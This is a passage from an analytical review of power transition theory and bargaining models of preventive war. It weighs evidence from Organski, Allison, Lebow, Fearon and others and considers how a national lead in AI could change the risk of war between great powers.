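In *Escalation to world war*, Houweling and Siccama (1992) reported a replication with a different measure of capability and many more cases. They took every pair of great powers from 1816 to 1975, divided the years into eight periods, and counted a pair as unequal if the two states' shares of capability differed by 20 per cent or more. They also ran the test on the three strongest powers alone, or four if a fourth overtook one of them.

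| Share of pairs that went to war | *The War Ledger*, contenders | Houweling and Siccama, strongest three or four | Houweling and Siccama, all great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 17 of 75 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 18 |
| One overtook the other | 5 of 10 | 8 of 17 | 12 of 26 |

In every column, close to half of the pairs in which one state overtook the other went to war. Among all great powers, that is twice the rate of the other pairs. In these data, equality without overtaking made almost no difference, since 22 per cent of the equal pairs fought and 23 per cent of the unequal ones.

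The 11 war pairs among the strongest states are weaker evidence than they look, because one war can supply several pairs. They appear to come from five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. Some of the pairs fit the theory badly. The United States and Germany count as an overtaking pair that fought because the United States passed Germany before 1914. But the United States joined a war that others had started, and it did so in 1917, largely over submarine attacks on shipping. The Korean War is included because of a coding rule. A state that joins the list of great powers with a higher score than an existing member counts as having overtaken it, so China could "overtake" others in 1950 by joining the list, in the year it went to war.

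The 20-year periods also obscure the order of events. If a war ruins one state and lets another pass it, both events fall in the same period, and the overtaking looks like the cause. Houweling and Siccama called their design rather primitive for reasons of this kind. They also knew of no study of how leaders in such states saw their changing position, so the link between a measured shift in power and a decision to fight remained a guess.

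A rival theory fits the same cases better. Charles Doran expected war at critical points in a single state's history, when its share of capability peaks, bottoms out, or changes from speeding up to slowing down. Of the 36 cases among the strongest powers, 20 had such a point and 11 of those led to war, while none of the 16 without one did. Doran's result concerns a state's own path, regardless of which state it is passing. But five wars are too few to choose between the two explanations.

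### Allies and grievances

Great powers seldom fight one another alone. In studies from 1989 onward, Woosang Kim measured each state's strength together with that of the allies likely to help it. Suppose a leader has 100 units of capability and a challenger has 70. If the challenger's allies would contribute 40 and the leader's only 10, each side has 110, and the challenger has already caught up. Kim found that great powers were more likely to fight when their strength, counted this way, was about equal. The pattern also held between 1648 and 1815, before industrialisation could have driven the kind of rise Organski had in mind.

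In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow questioned whether war is especially likely at the moment one state overtakes another. They argued that a shift both sides can foresee should change the rising state's demands in the same way whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, dislikes the present arrangements and expects war to do it little harm. They also rejected the idea that grievances built up over decades produce world wars, because a state would not start a war it expected to be long and bloody. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland, and both grew as other great powers joined in. In their account, power transitions cause small wars, and alliances and linked disputes determine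 whether those wars spread. Houweling and Siccama suggested a similar explanation, but in theirs wars spread when capability is so widely scattered that no state is strong enough to stop them.

About half of the overtakings passed without war, so something must separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Organski thought it was the challenger's dissatisfaction with the existing order, but *The War Ledger* had no measure of this. In 1996, Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner proposed treating a challenger as committed to change if it built up its military unusually fast compared with the leading state. War was more likely when such a build-up coincided with parity, both among the great powers and in regional hierarchies in South America. But states arm when they expect to fight, whatever the reason, so a build-up may reflect how close war is rather than how dissatisfied the challenger is.

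Sample (2018) argues in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction* that growth can affect a state's discontent in two ways. It makes the state more powerful, which can set it against an order built around others, but also richer, which tends to reconcile it to that order. Between two states, conflict over territory creates the most discontent. Sample tested this on "politically relevant" pairs (neighbours, and pairs that include a great power) from 1950 to 2001 and found strong support. Those years contain no great-power war except, arguably, Korea, so the evidence comes almost entirely from lesser conflicts.

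Joint satisfaction may lead states to integrate as well as prevent war between them. In *From War to Integration* (2003), Brian Efird, Jacek Kugler and Gaspare Genna used relative power, hierarchy and joint satisfaction to identify when states fight and when they integrate, and reported that two centuries of data confirmed the pattern. France and West Germany, which were close in strength, are the obvious example. They began to merge their coal and steel industries six years after the Second World War.

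### Level pairs and lopsided pairs

Most statistical work on the question covers pairs of states of every size. In 1976 Erich Weede found that a ten-to-one advantage kept the peace between neighbouring Asian states. In 1992 Stuart Bremer examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war less likely where one side was overwhelmingly stronger, although a shared border mattered much more. Many later studies agree that evenly matched pairs fight more often than unequal ones. These studies cover thousands of cases and are the broadest statistical support for the idea that equality is dangerous.

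Douglas Gibler argued in 2017 that parity and conflict go together because of when and where states came into being. States that form in the same region at the same time, as the republics of Spanish America did in the early nineteenth century, tend to start out with similar strength and unsettled borders. On this account, unequal pairs of states are more peaceful mainly because they are further apart or settled their borders long ago. Once Gibler took account of the conditions under which each pair had entered the international system, parity no longer predicted conflict. If he is right, two states that become equal in strength through growth have no special reason to fight.

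*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) identifies another fault in the usual measure, the capability ratio. It ignores size, so two tiny states and two giants can have the same ratio. Powerful states have more means and more reasons to get into conflicts, and Hegre found that size and distance together predict conflict between states better than any other factor in studies of pairs. Unequal pairs still look more peaceful once the analysis includes size. But if one state grows while the other stands still, the risk rises, because the effect of its greater power outweighs the effect of the wider gap. So a leading state that used AI to pull further ahead could not assume that the wider gap would make war less likely.

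The balance of power between two states also depends on location, because armed forces lose strength as they operate further from home. Researchers call this the loss-of-strength gradient. The United States could be much stronger than China globally but no more than its equal around Taiwan. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies of relative power go wrong when they leave out location, and reports that scholars still disagree on whether disputes are more likely when two states are equally powerful or when one is much stronger.

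### Who fought whom since 1648

The most direct challenge to power transition theory is *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009), which examined historical cases and found little support for any of the theory's main predictions. Lebow and Valentino concluded that no state had ever been able to arrange the international system to suit itself for long at the other great powers' expense, so Organski's hierarchy of states usually had no dominant power at the top. They also found that transitions were rare, seldom came from differences in economic growth, and more often resulted from wars than caused them.

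Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) extended this work to 94 wars since 1648 that involved a great, rising or dominant power. Rising and dominant powers fought each other only twice, when England joined France against Spain in 1648 and when China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950. Rising powers more often attacked weak or declining states, and the established powers usually admitted successful newcomers to their ranks.

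That count of two depends on the categories. In Lebow's scheme, France was the dominant power until 1815 and the United States from 1917, so no war in the century between could count as one between a rising power and a dominant one. Germany appears as a great power from 1871 and Japan from 1905, and neither counts as rising again until well after 1945. These labels exclude Germany's war with Britain in 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, two of the wars that a believer in power transitions would name first. Lebow took the labels from historians and from contemporaries' perceptions of power. This is defensible because leaders act on what they perceive, but it determines much of the result before any wars are counted.

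Other parts of Lebow's evidence depend less on the labels. Rising powers made 29 of the 120 decisions to start a war, or 24 per cent, and account for 24 per cent of the years in the data, so they did not start wars disproportionately often. Dominant powers made 20 per cent of the decisions but account for only 9 per cent of the years. Lebow also counts nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. In six, the state that started the war expected a short fight with a weaker opponent and misjudged who would join in. This agrees with Kim and Morrow's account of how large wars begin.

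Lebow's main claim is that the most common motive for war is standing, a state's rank in the eyes of others. It accounts for 62 of the 107 motives he recorded, compared with 19 for security, 11 for revenge and eight for material interest. Lebow says that he favoured other motives wherever he could, and for 1914 he gave security equal weight with standing. Even so, he made the judgements that support his own theory. His finding also conflicts less with Organski's theory than he believes. A rising state that fights to win recognition closely resembles Organski's dissatisfied challenger, although it usually attacks a state weaker than the leader first.

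### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known version of the argument comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He uses "Thucydides's Trap" to describe the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In a 2015 article on the Belfer Center website, he wrote that 12 of 16 such rivalries over 500 years had ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the rivalries.

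| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| First half of 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| First half of 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Yes |
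| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
| Early 20th century | Britain, France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
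| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No |

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page, Allison's team started from broad histories of the past five centuries, noted every rivalry that the historians described as one between a rising and a ruling power, and checked each against specialist accounts. The team aimed to include every such case and argued that this avoided selection bias. It would if historians noticed peaceful overtakings as readily as wars, which is doubtful. Lebow and Valentino measured power by multiplying a country's economic output by its population. By that measure, the United States passed Russia in 1895 and China passed the United States in the 1980s, both without war, and neither transition is on Allison's list.

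The list has also changed. MacDougall (2017) pointed out that the count was 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014, and that Allison's book *Destined for War* replaced one of the peaceful cases from the 2015 article with another. The project's website listed 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war. Adding them all would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent.

Several of the cases stretch the idea of a rising power. The Habsburgs rose suddenly in 1519 because the princes of the Holy Roman Empire elected Charles of Spain as emperor. Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War in 1630, 12 years after a revolt in Bohemia had started it. Japan was far from parity with the United States when it attacked in 1941, since the American economy was about five times the size of its own. The rivals also competed for different things, from overseas trade to land power in central Europe, and some rivalries lasted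 more than a century, which left plenty of time for a war to break out.

Richard Hanania is among the critics who object that Allison's cases lack clear definitions and leave out other causes of war. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania notes that Allison addresses the complaint about the small number of cases in an appendix titled "Seven Straw Men". Steve Chan, in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, also objects to measurement problems and vague causal mechanisms, but allows that China and the United States might still fight.

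Allison's count also lacks a comparison group, so it can't show whether great powers fought more often when a rival was rising than when none was. Lebow reports that great powers were at war for 95 per cent of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and 71 per cent of the eighteenth, but only 29 per cent of the years between 1815 and 1914. Six of Allison's 12 wars come from rivalries that began before 1800, when almost any list of great-power rivalries would have included many wars. Houweling and Siccama did use a comparison group, and their overtaking pairs fought 46 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for other pairs.

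Other causes fit Allison's cases equally well. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the 16 rivalries by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. The article also distinguishes general probability, which describes a class of cases, from the probability of a single event. A doctor who knows that three-quarters of patients with an illness recover will still give a different forecast for a 90-year-old. The chance of war between America and China likewise depends on which class they belong to. The share of rivalries that ended in war is 75 per cent for all 16, 90 per cent for those with alliances and zero for the two since 1945. The count gives no basis for choosing among these rates. Even if the 16 were a random sample from a single class, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

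Whether China has overtaken the United States depends on the measure. It did so in the 1990s by CINC scores and in the mid-2010s by GDP adjusted for local prices. It has not done so by GDP at market exchange rates, or by Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by income per head. If the risk of war is greatest when one state overtakes another, the most dangerous moment may have passed without war in the 1990s or may still be to come.

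### How much catching up adds

The only usable figure for great powers is Houweling and Siccama's estimate that the risk of war doubles when one overtakes another. It is probably too high, since some of the overtakings resulted from war or from the coding rules. If only half of the extra risk is real, a yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes 1.5 per cent, or about 14 per cent over a decade instead of just under 10. Their data also don't show that a shift becomes dangerous only at the point of overtaking. If Kim and Morrow are right, a rise from 50 to 70 per cent of a rival's strength could be as dangerous, and AI might affect the risk of war without any state overtaking another.

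These studies of great powers detect no added risk when a state equals its rival in power without overtaking it. Among states in general, equal power is associated with more conflict, but old border disputes may account for much of the difference.

Dissatisfaction with the existing order probably explains much of why some states went to war when one overtook another and others did not. The United States passed Britain peacefully partly because Britain repeatedly gave way in disputes and because the two countries wanted much the same kind of world. But researchers have mostly inferred dissatisfaction from signs such as arms build-ups, which also appear when war is near for other reasons. Territorial claims are better evidence because they are visible long before any fighting, and Sample's results suggest that power shifts are most dangerous where such claims exist. The main one between China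 and the United States is over Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. China's growing wealth should have made it more content with the existing order, but its growing power also gives it more means to press that claim.

Kim and Morrow's argument suggests that grievances like this need not build up, because a declining state that sees the shift coming can make concessions as its rival grows. Britain made such concessions to the United States. But concessions also strengthen the rising state, and a declining state may refuse to make them if it suspects its rival will demand more.

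## Why a fast shift can make war rational

A declining state may be right to refuse concessions to a rising one, and even to attack it. This is hard to explain, because two states that know the odds of a war could divide what is at stake according to those odds and avoid the damage of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any account of war between rational governments has to explain why they could not reach such a deal.

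Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one state is stronger, the range of such splits shifts but does not disappear. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects $70 from war and will not accept less, but the other expects to lose $10 by fighting and would rather concede everything.

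Several familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. Leaders may expect to gain from fighting, and no world government can stop them, but the same is true in many disputes that end peacefully. Fearon found two explanations that do account for the failure to reach a bargain. The first is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and has reason to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break.

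Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne, which gave rise to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. He thought that money or concessions on other issues could usually compensate the side that went without. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that fighting over such a prize is also a commitment problem. Two claimants could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser would not accept the result.

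### Secrets and bluffs

In the $100 example, both sides know that the odds of winning are even, but suppose state A does not know whether a war would cost state B $10 or $30. B will give up $60 rather than fight in the first case and $80 in the second, so A can safely demand $60. But if A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's cost is $30, demanding $80 brings A $65 on average, so A does better by accepting a 30 per cent risk of war. Asking B would not help, because B would claim a cost of $10 either way.

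In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since Germany's leaders knew that Russia would talk this way even if it planned to back down. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops or staking its reputation, because a bluffer would hesitate to do so. But those steps also make it harder to back down, so they can cause the war they were intended to prevent.

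Private information does not fully explain war. It implies that war should become less likely as rivals learn about each other, but Powell points out that Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and went to war once it had become fairly sure of them. Britain had learned that it would rather fight Hitler than satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

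### Promises that a stronger state would break

Commitment problems can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. Fearon compares one kind to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. Between states, this leads to pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks its rival is about to. Suppose that in the $100 dispute, whoever strikes first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either side. No peaceful division is safe, because $100 can't be split so that both sides get $55.

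Preventive war, by contrast, is a response to a rival's expected growth, whether or not anyone is about to attack. In a 1987 article, Levy proposed that the motive grows with the expected rate of decline, the size of the future disadvantage, the chance of a later war, and the chance of winning now with acceptable losses. In Fearon's account, a declining state can have this motive even if it expects no later war, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have relied on the promise, because it would have had little choice but to give way if Russia later broke it.

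### How fast is too fast

Fearon turned this reasoning into a model in which two states divide a stake worth 1 every year. They value next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth *V* = 1/(1 − *d*). The declining state would win a war with probability *q*1 now and *q*2 from next year on. The winner takes the whole stream, and the war costs the declining state *c*, so fighting now is worth *V*·*q*1 − *c* to it.

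To keep the peace, the most the rising state can offer this year is the whole stake, which is worth 1. From next year it will be stronger, and it will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with whatever fighting would then be worth, or with nothing if fighting would be worth less than that. The declining state does better to fight now if

*V*·*q*1 − *c* > 1 + *d*·max(0, *V*·*q*2 − *c*).

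If the discount factor is 0.95, *V* is 20. A declining state with a 70 per cent chance of winning now, in a war that costs two years' worth of the stake, expects 14 − 2 = 12 from fighting, the same as receiving 0.6 every year for ever. If power were not shifting, it would settle for 0.6 a year. Each percentage point that it is about to lose from its chance of winning makes waiting worth 0.19 less (0.01 × 20 × 0.95), and the rising state has to make that up this year. The rising state must hand over 0.79 of this year's stake if the chance is about to fall by one point, and all of it if the fall is 2.1 points. If the fall is larger, even the whole of this year's stake is not enough.

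A threshold of two points is surprisingly low, given that the declining state would lose two years of the stake by going to war. That loss matters so little because the declining state would keep what it saved by avoiding war only until the next year, when the rising state would use the threat of war to take it.

Powell asked when peace becomes impossible whichever state makes the offers, and found that the shift in power in one period must exceed the total that both sides would lose by fighting. This condition assumes the case most favourable to peace, in which the declining state gets everything saved by avoiding war next year. If each side would lose the equivalent of two years of the stake in a war, the threshold rises from 2 percentage points to 22. The table gives the smallest one-year fall, in percentage points, that makes war rational under each assumption.

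| Cost of war to each side, in years of the stake | Rising state sets the terms next year | Declining state gets the best possible terms next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 53 |
| 10 | 4.2 | No fall is enough |
| 14 | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |

Real bargaining must lie somewhere between the two columns, and nobody knows where. So we can't use the model to work out how many points of military advantage AI would have to add before a rival had reason to attack. In the model, whether war is rational depends on how far power will move before the two sides can bargain again, compared with the cost of war. If war costs two years of the stake, a fall of ten points in one year makes war rational in the first column. The same fall spread evenly over ten years does not, because the rising state can compensate its rival for each year's small decline.

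In the first column, the threshold rises only modestly, from 1.6 points for a war that costs nothing to almost 5 for one that costs just under 13 years of the stake. Above 13 years, a state has no reason to fight even if its decline is certain and total, because holding the whole stake for one year and then losing it all is worth more than going to war. Nuclear weapons might push the cost of any war between great powers above that level.

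The model measures the losses from a war relative to the stake, so the same casualties matter less when more depends on the outcome. Losses equal to ten years of a disputed province's value would equal only two years of the value of a stake five times as large. If leaders came to believe that AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states), they might accept a war that they would never fight over a border.

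Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European states once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A country ahead in AI could in principle share chips or models for the same reason.

But sharing can also be dangerous, because some concessions make the side that receives them stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which the weaker side can keep giving ground without a war if each concession shifts power only a little. War becomes possible if one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes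 a sudden jump in the odds of winning.

### Slow shifts that last

Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a shift too slow to cause war in any single year can cause one if it goes on for long enough, even if bargaining works well. Powell's condition might suggest otherwise because it compares one period only with the next.

A decline spread over several years can make war rational even if no single year's fall would. Using the numbers above, suppose each side's cost of war is 2 and the declining state will get the best possible terms. A fall in one year would then have to reach 22 percentage points to make war rational. But suppose the state's chance of winning falls by five points a year for ten years, from 70 to 20 per cent. Even if it received the entire stake for those ten years and the best possible terms afterwards, peace would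 be worth 11.6 to it today, while fighting now would be worth 12. The rising state cannot credibly promise more, because once it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will insist on a matching share.

A steady lead in AI-driven economic growth could be as dangerous as a sudden breakthrough if the trailing state believed the lead would last. A trailing state that expected to copy the technology within a few years would have much less reason to fight.

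### Growth, risk and the price of peace

The model assumes that the declining state alone decides whether there is a war. In Kim and Morrow's model, by contrast, the rising state must be willing to issue a challenge and the declining state must be willing to resist it. *War and Power*, a set of university lecture notes, works through a version of Kim and Morrow's model in which time runs from −1 to 1 and the two states are equally strong at 0. At each moment, the declining state compares the cost of war, *C*, with what it would lose by submitting from then on. If it is risk-neutral, it resists challenges until time 1 − √(12*C*/*γ*), where *γ* is how fast its rival is gaining on it, and submits to every challenge after that.

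The formula supports their view that the moment of overtaking is not special. If *γ* is 0.5 and war costs 0.02, the declining state resists until 0.31, well after its rival has passed it. If war costs 0.08, it gives up at −0.39, long before its rival passes it. The declining state resists longer when its rival grows faster. With *γ* at 0.9 and war still costing 0.08, it holds out until −0.03.

But Kim and Morrow found that a rising state is generally less willing to fight when it is growing faster, because it gains more by waiting. So a rapid shift makes the declining state more willing to fight and the rising state less willing. This is some reassurance against a state with better AI starting a war over a demand, but not against a preventive attack, which needs only one willing state.

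Kim and Morrow's results on attitudes to risk are less secure. In their model, a more cautious declining state usually resists for longer, but an equally reasonable formula for its preferences, used in the lecture notes, generally gives the opposite result.

The models also define dissatisfaction precisely, which power transition theory did not. A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from a war than it has now. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. War is then worth 50 per cent of the stake to it, so it is satisfied if it holds 55 per cent now and dissatisfied if it holds 20 per cent. Powell (1996) concluded that the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's power and its share of the benefits, not on whether the two states are equally powerful. If AI rapidly made a state stronger, such a gap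 would open unless its rivals adjusted just as quickly.

Most bargaining models leave out the costs of peace, which Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005) lists as a separate reason why rational states fight. Suppose a state holds half of a stake worth 1 a year and must spend 0.15 a year on arms to deter its rival. Peace is worth 7 to it (20 years' worth of 0.35). An even-odds war that costs 2 and removes the need for those arms is worth 8 (20 years' worth of 0.5, minus 2), so the state does better to attack, even though deterrence would have worked. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Dwight Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. An open-ended race to build better AI could create the same temptation if it became expensive enough.

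Power can shift within a state too. Suppose a ruling party takes 80 per cent of what its country gets while it is in office and 20 per cent when it is out. It has an even chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. The country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake. The country as a whole should accept any settlement that gives it more than 48 per cent of the stake, and its opponent would concede up to 68 per cent. But the ruling party prefers war to any settlement below 71 per cent. In Powell's model this leads to a war that leaves both countries worse off.

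### Shifts that a government chooses

Economic growth shifts power gradually and visibly. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come instead from a decision to build something, usually a weapon. If a rival can see that decision, it can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready. A government that believes the threat will not start building, so peace holds even though the shift would have been large.

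This no longer holds when a government can invest in secret. It may then hope to confront its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof of a secret programme. In the model above, suppose that war costs two years of the stake, that the rising state sets the terms, and that the declining state suspects a secret programme will cut its chance of winning by 20 percentage points next year. Attacking is the better choice if the suspicion has more than about a one-in-ten chance of being right.

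Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not building anything. A strong threat deters most governments that would otherwise have cheated, but the attacker can't tell which ones have been deterred. If it stopped acting on suspicion, governments would again have reason to cheat.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration said that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington was willing to act on weak evidence because it expected the war to be easy and thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would greatly weaken American power in the Gulf. The administration also had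 other motives, including the wish to remove Saddam Hussein, and critics argue that officials chose the evidence to suit a decision they had already made. The case makes it plausible that fear of a shift in power can lead to war, but it does not prove that this fear caused the invasion.

AI programmes fit this pattern better than steel mills did. Governments choose to fund them, and a rival may see the data centres without knowing what the models inside can do. But Iraq was a weak state that could not retaliate against the United States, so we can learn little from its case about whether a great power would attack another on suspicion.

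### When both sides expect to win

Preventive war requires the two sides to agree, at least roughly, on who is gaining, but wars can also start because they disagree. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations hold different views of their relative strength. Suppose war costs each state in the $100 dispute $20. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. A settlement exists as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 per cent, so they can still make a deal if each puts its chance at 65 per cent, but not if each puts it at 75 per cent.

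The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's main example. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. It repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, which Russia refused because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could not correct this mistake because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to stop it.

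Fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their relative strength. A rational leader should also become less confident when an apparently weaker opponent refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way in a crisis, and suspected that many disagreements about strength come less from secrets than from analysts judging the same complicated evidence differently. New weapons make such disagreements more likely. No two great powers have yet fought each other with the most advanced AI, so each could study the same exercises and conclude that its own systems were better.

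Even a good account of these mechanisms would not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance, and we cannot fully explain why one did and another did not.

Openness about AI would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. If a trailing state doubts its rival's progress, it has less reason to attack now, but it is more likely to reject demands that the rival is strong enough to enforce. If it learns the truth, it may give in to those demands or decide it must fight before the gap widens. A leading state that wanted to prove its progress would also face Japan's difficulty, because convincingly demonstrating an AI system that can break into military networks would show the other side which weaknesses to repair.

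## What states have done when a rival was rising fast

The bargaining model of preventive war depends on how leaders expect power to shift, but data on capability record only past power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) builds a statistical model to forecast states' future power and uses the forecasts as a stand-in for those expectations. The better a state's forecast chance of winning a future war, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

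Other tests have found weaker links between power shifts and conflict. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) found that the motive was common but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter in an online course, tests whether pairs of states about to undergo a power shift were more likely to start a militarised dispute. It covers neighbouring states and pairs that include a major power from 1816 to 2010, and measures the shift over the following year on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state's share of world capability grows from 0.10 to 0.11 while its rival stays at 0.10, the shift is 0.09, close to the average of 0.08. Larger shifts went with more disputes, but the difference was negligible in practice.

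A small average effect is consistent with the theory, because in the bargaining model a shift in power causes war only above some threshold. Most yearly shifts are small, so a test for risk that rises steadily with the size of the shift mainly measures shifts below that threshold.

### The speed of the shift

*Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, an MIT thesis by Fogg (2009), tested the effect of speed directly, using about 571,000 pair-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1821 and 2001. Fogg measured how fast the gap between two states' CINC scores had changed over the previous five years. The thesis counts any use of force, however small, as "war", which gave 616 cases, or 0.11 per cent of the pair-years.

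In Fogg's main regression, going from no shift in power to the fastest shift in the data adds about 6 percentage points to the yearly risk, but hardly any pairs of states come near that extreme. A shift one standard deviation faster adds only about 0.2 points, which is still large compared with the base risk of 0.11%. Before Fogg controlled for other factors, the risk rose steeply only among the fastest fifth of shifts, as it would if there were a threshold.

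Fogg's finding holds only when the speed of a shift is measured in absolute terms. Suppose two powerful states have scores of 0.20 and 0.10, two small states have 0.002 and 0.001, and the gap in each pair closes by a tenth. The powerful states' shift is 100 times as large in absolute terms, but the two shifts are identical in proportion to the states' size. With the proportional measure, faster shifts went with very slightly less use of force. Powerful states fight more often anyway, so the absolute measure may partly reflect their size, even though Fogg tried to control for it.

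Causation could also run the other way. Fogg acknowledges that a state expecting an attack will arm quickly. A state already at war with one enemy mobilises too, so its power appears to rise rapidly relative to every other country it later fights. Speed may also reduce the danger in one way. Fogg cites 1997 work by Alsharabati that found slow transitions more dangerous, because the two states spend longer as near-equals and have more time to stumble into a fight.

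In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) argues that the starting balance of power matters as well as the size of the shift. A state loses less by fighting a weak rival and can be fairly certain of the outcome, so a smaller expected shift is enough to make an attack worthwhile. A poster on the same project covers 113 cases in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, and estimates a 16 per cent chance of preventive conflict in a typical case. The chance was 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq than for one as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq. If that is right, a shift between near-equals, such as the United States and China, has to be much larger to be dangerous.

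Leaders also have to judge how likely a shift in power is. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which the most dangerous shifts are improbable but extreme. Superintelligence would be such a shift if leaders thought it unlikely but decisive. The paper has no direct evidence for this result, because it uses its data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 only to test whether higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

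### The shifts that left no war to count

Suppose 100 states each face a rival that is about to become much stronger. In 60 cases the two sides agree to limit the rival's growth, in 30 the rival grows and nobody fights, and in 10 the declining state attacks. The risk of war is 10 per cent. A researcher who overlooked the 60 settlements would count 10 wars in 40 cases and put the risk at 25 per cent. A researcher who counted only the shifts that actually took place might find 30 shifts and no wars, because a successful attack stops the rival's growth.

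This selection problem affects every test of the preventive motive, and its net effect could go either way. Settlements are easy to overlook because they don't appear in lists of wars. Between 1949 and 1955, for example, France faced the recovery of West Germany, whose predecessor had invaded it three times in 70 years. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and it put its new army under NATO command. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, treats this as successful reassurance. Lists of wars also leave out governments that never started building a weapon because they believed a rival's threat to attack.

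Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides which pairs face a shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had volunteers play a two-stage bargaining game between a rising power and a declining one. In each stage, the rising power made an offer, and the declining power accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising power's odds of winning a fight increased. Players fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller. This is the cleanest evidence that the size of a shift matters, but no lives depended on the players' decisions.

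### Twelve shifts between great powers

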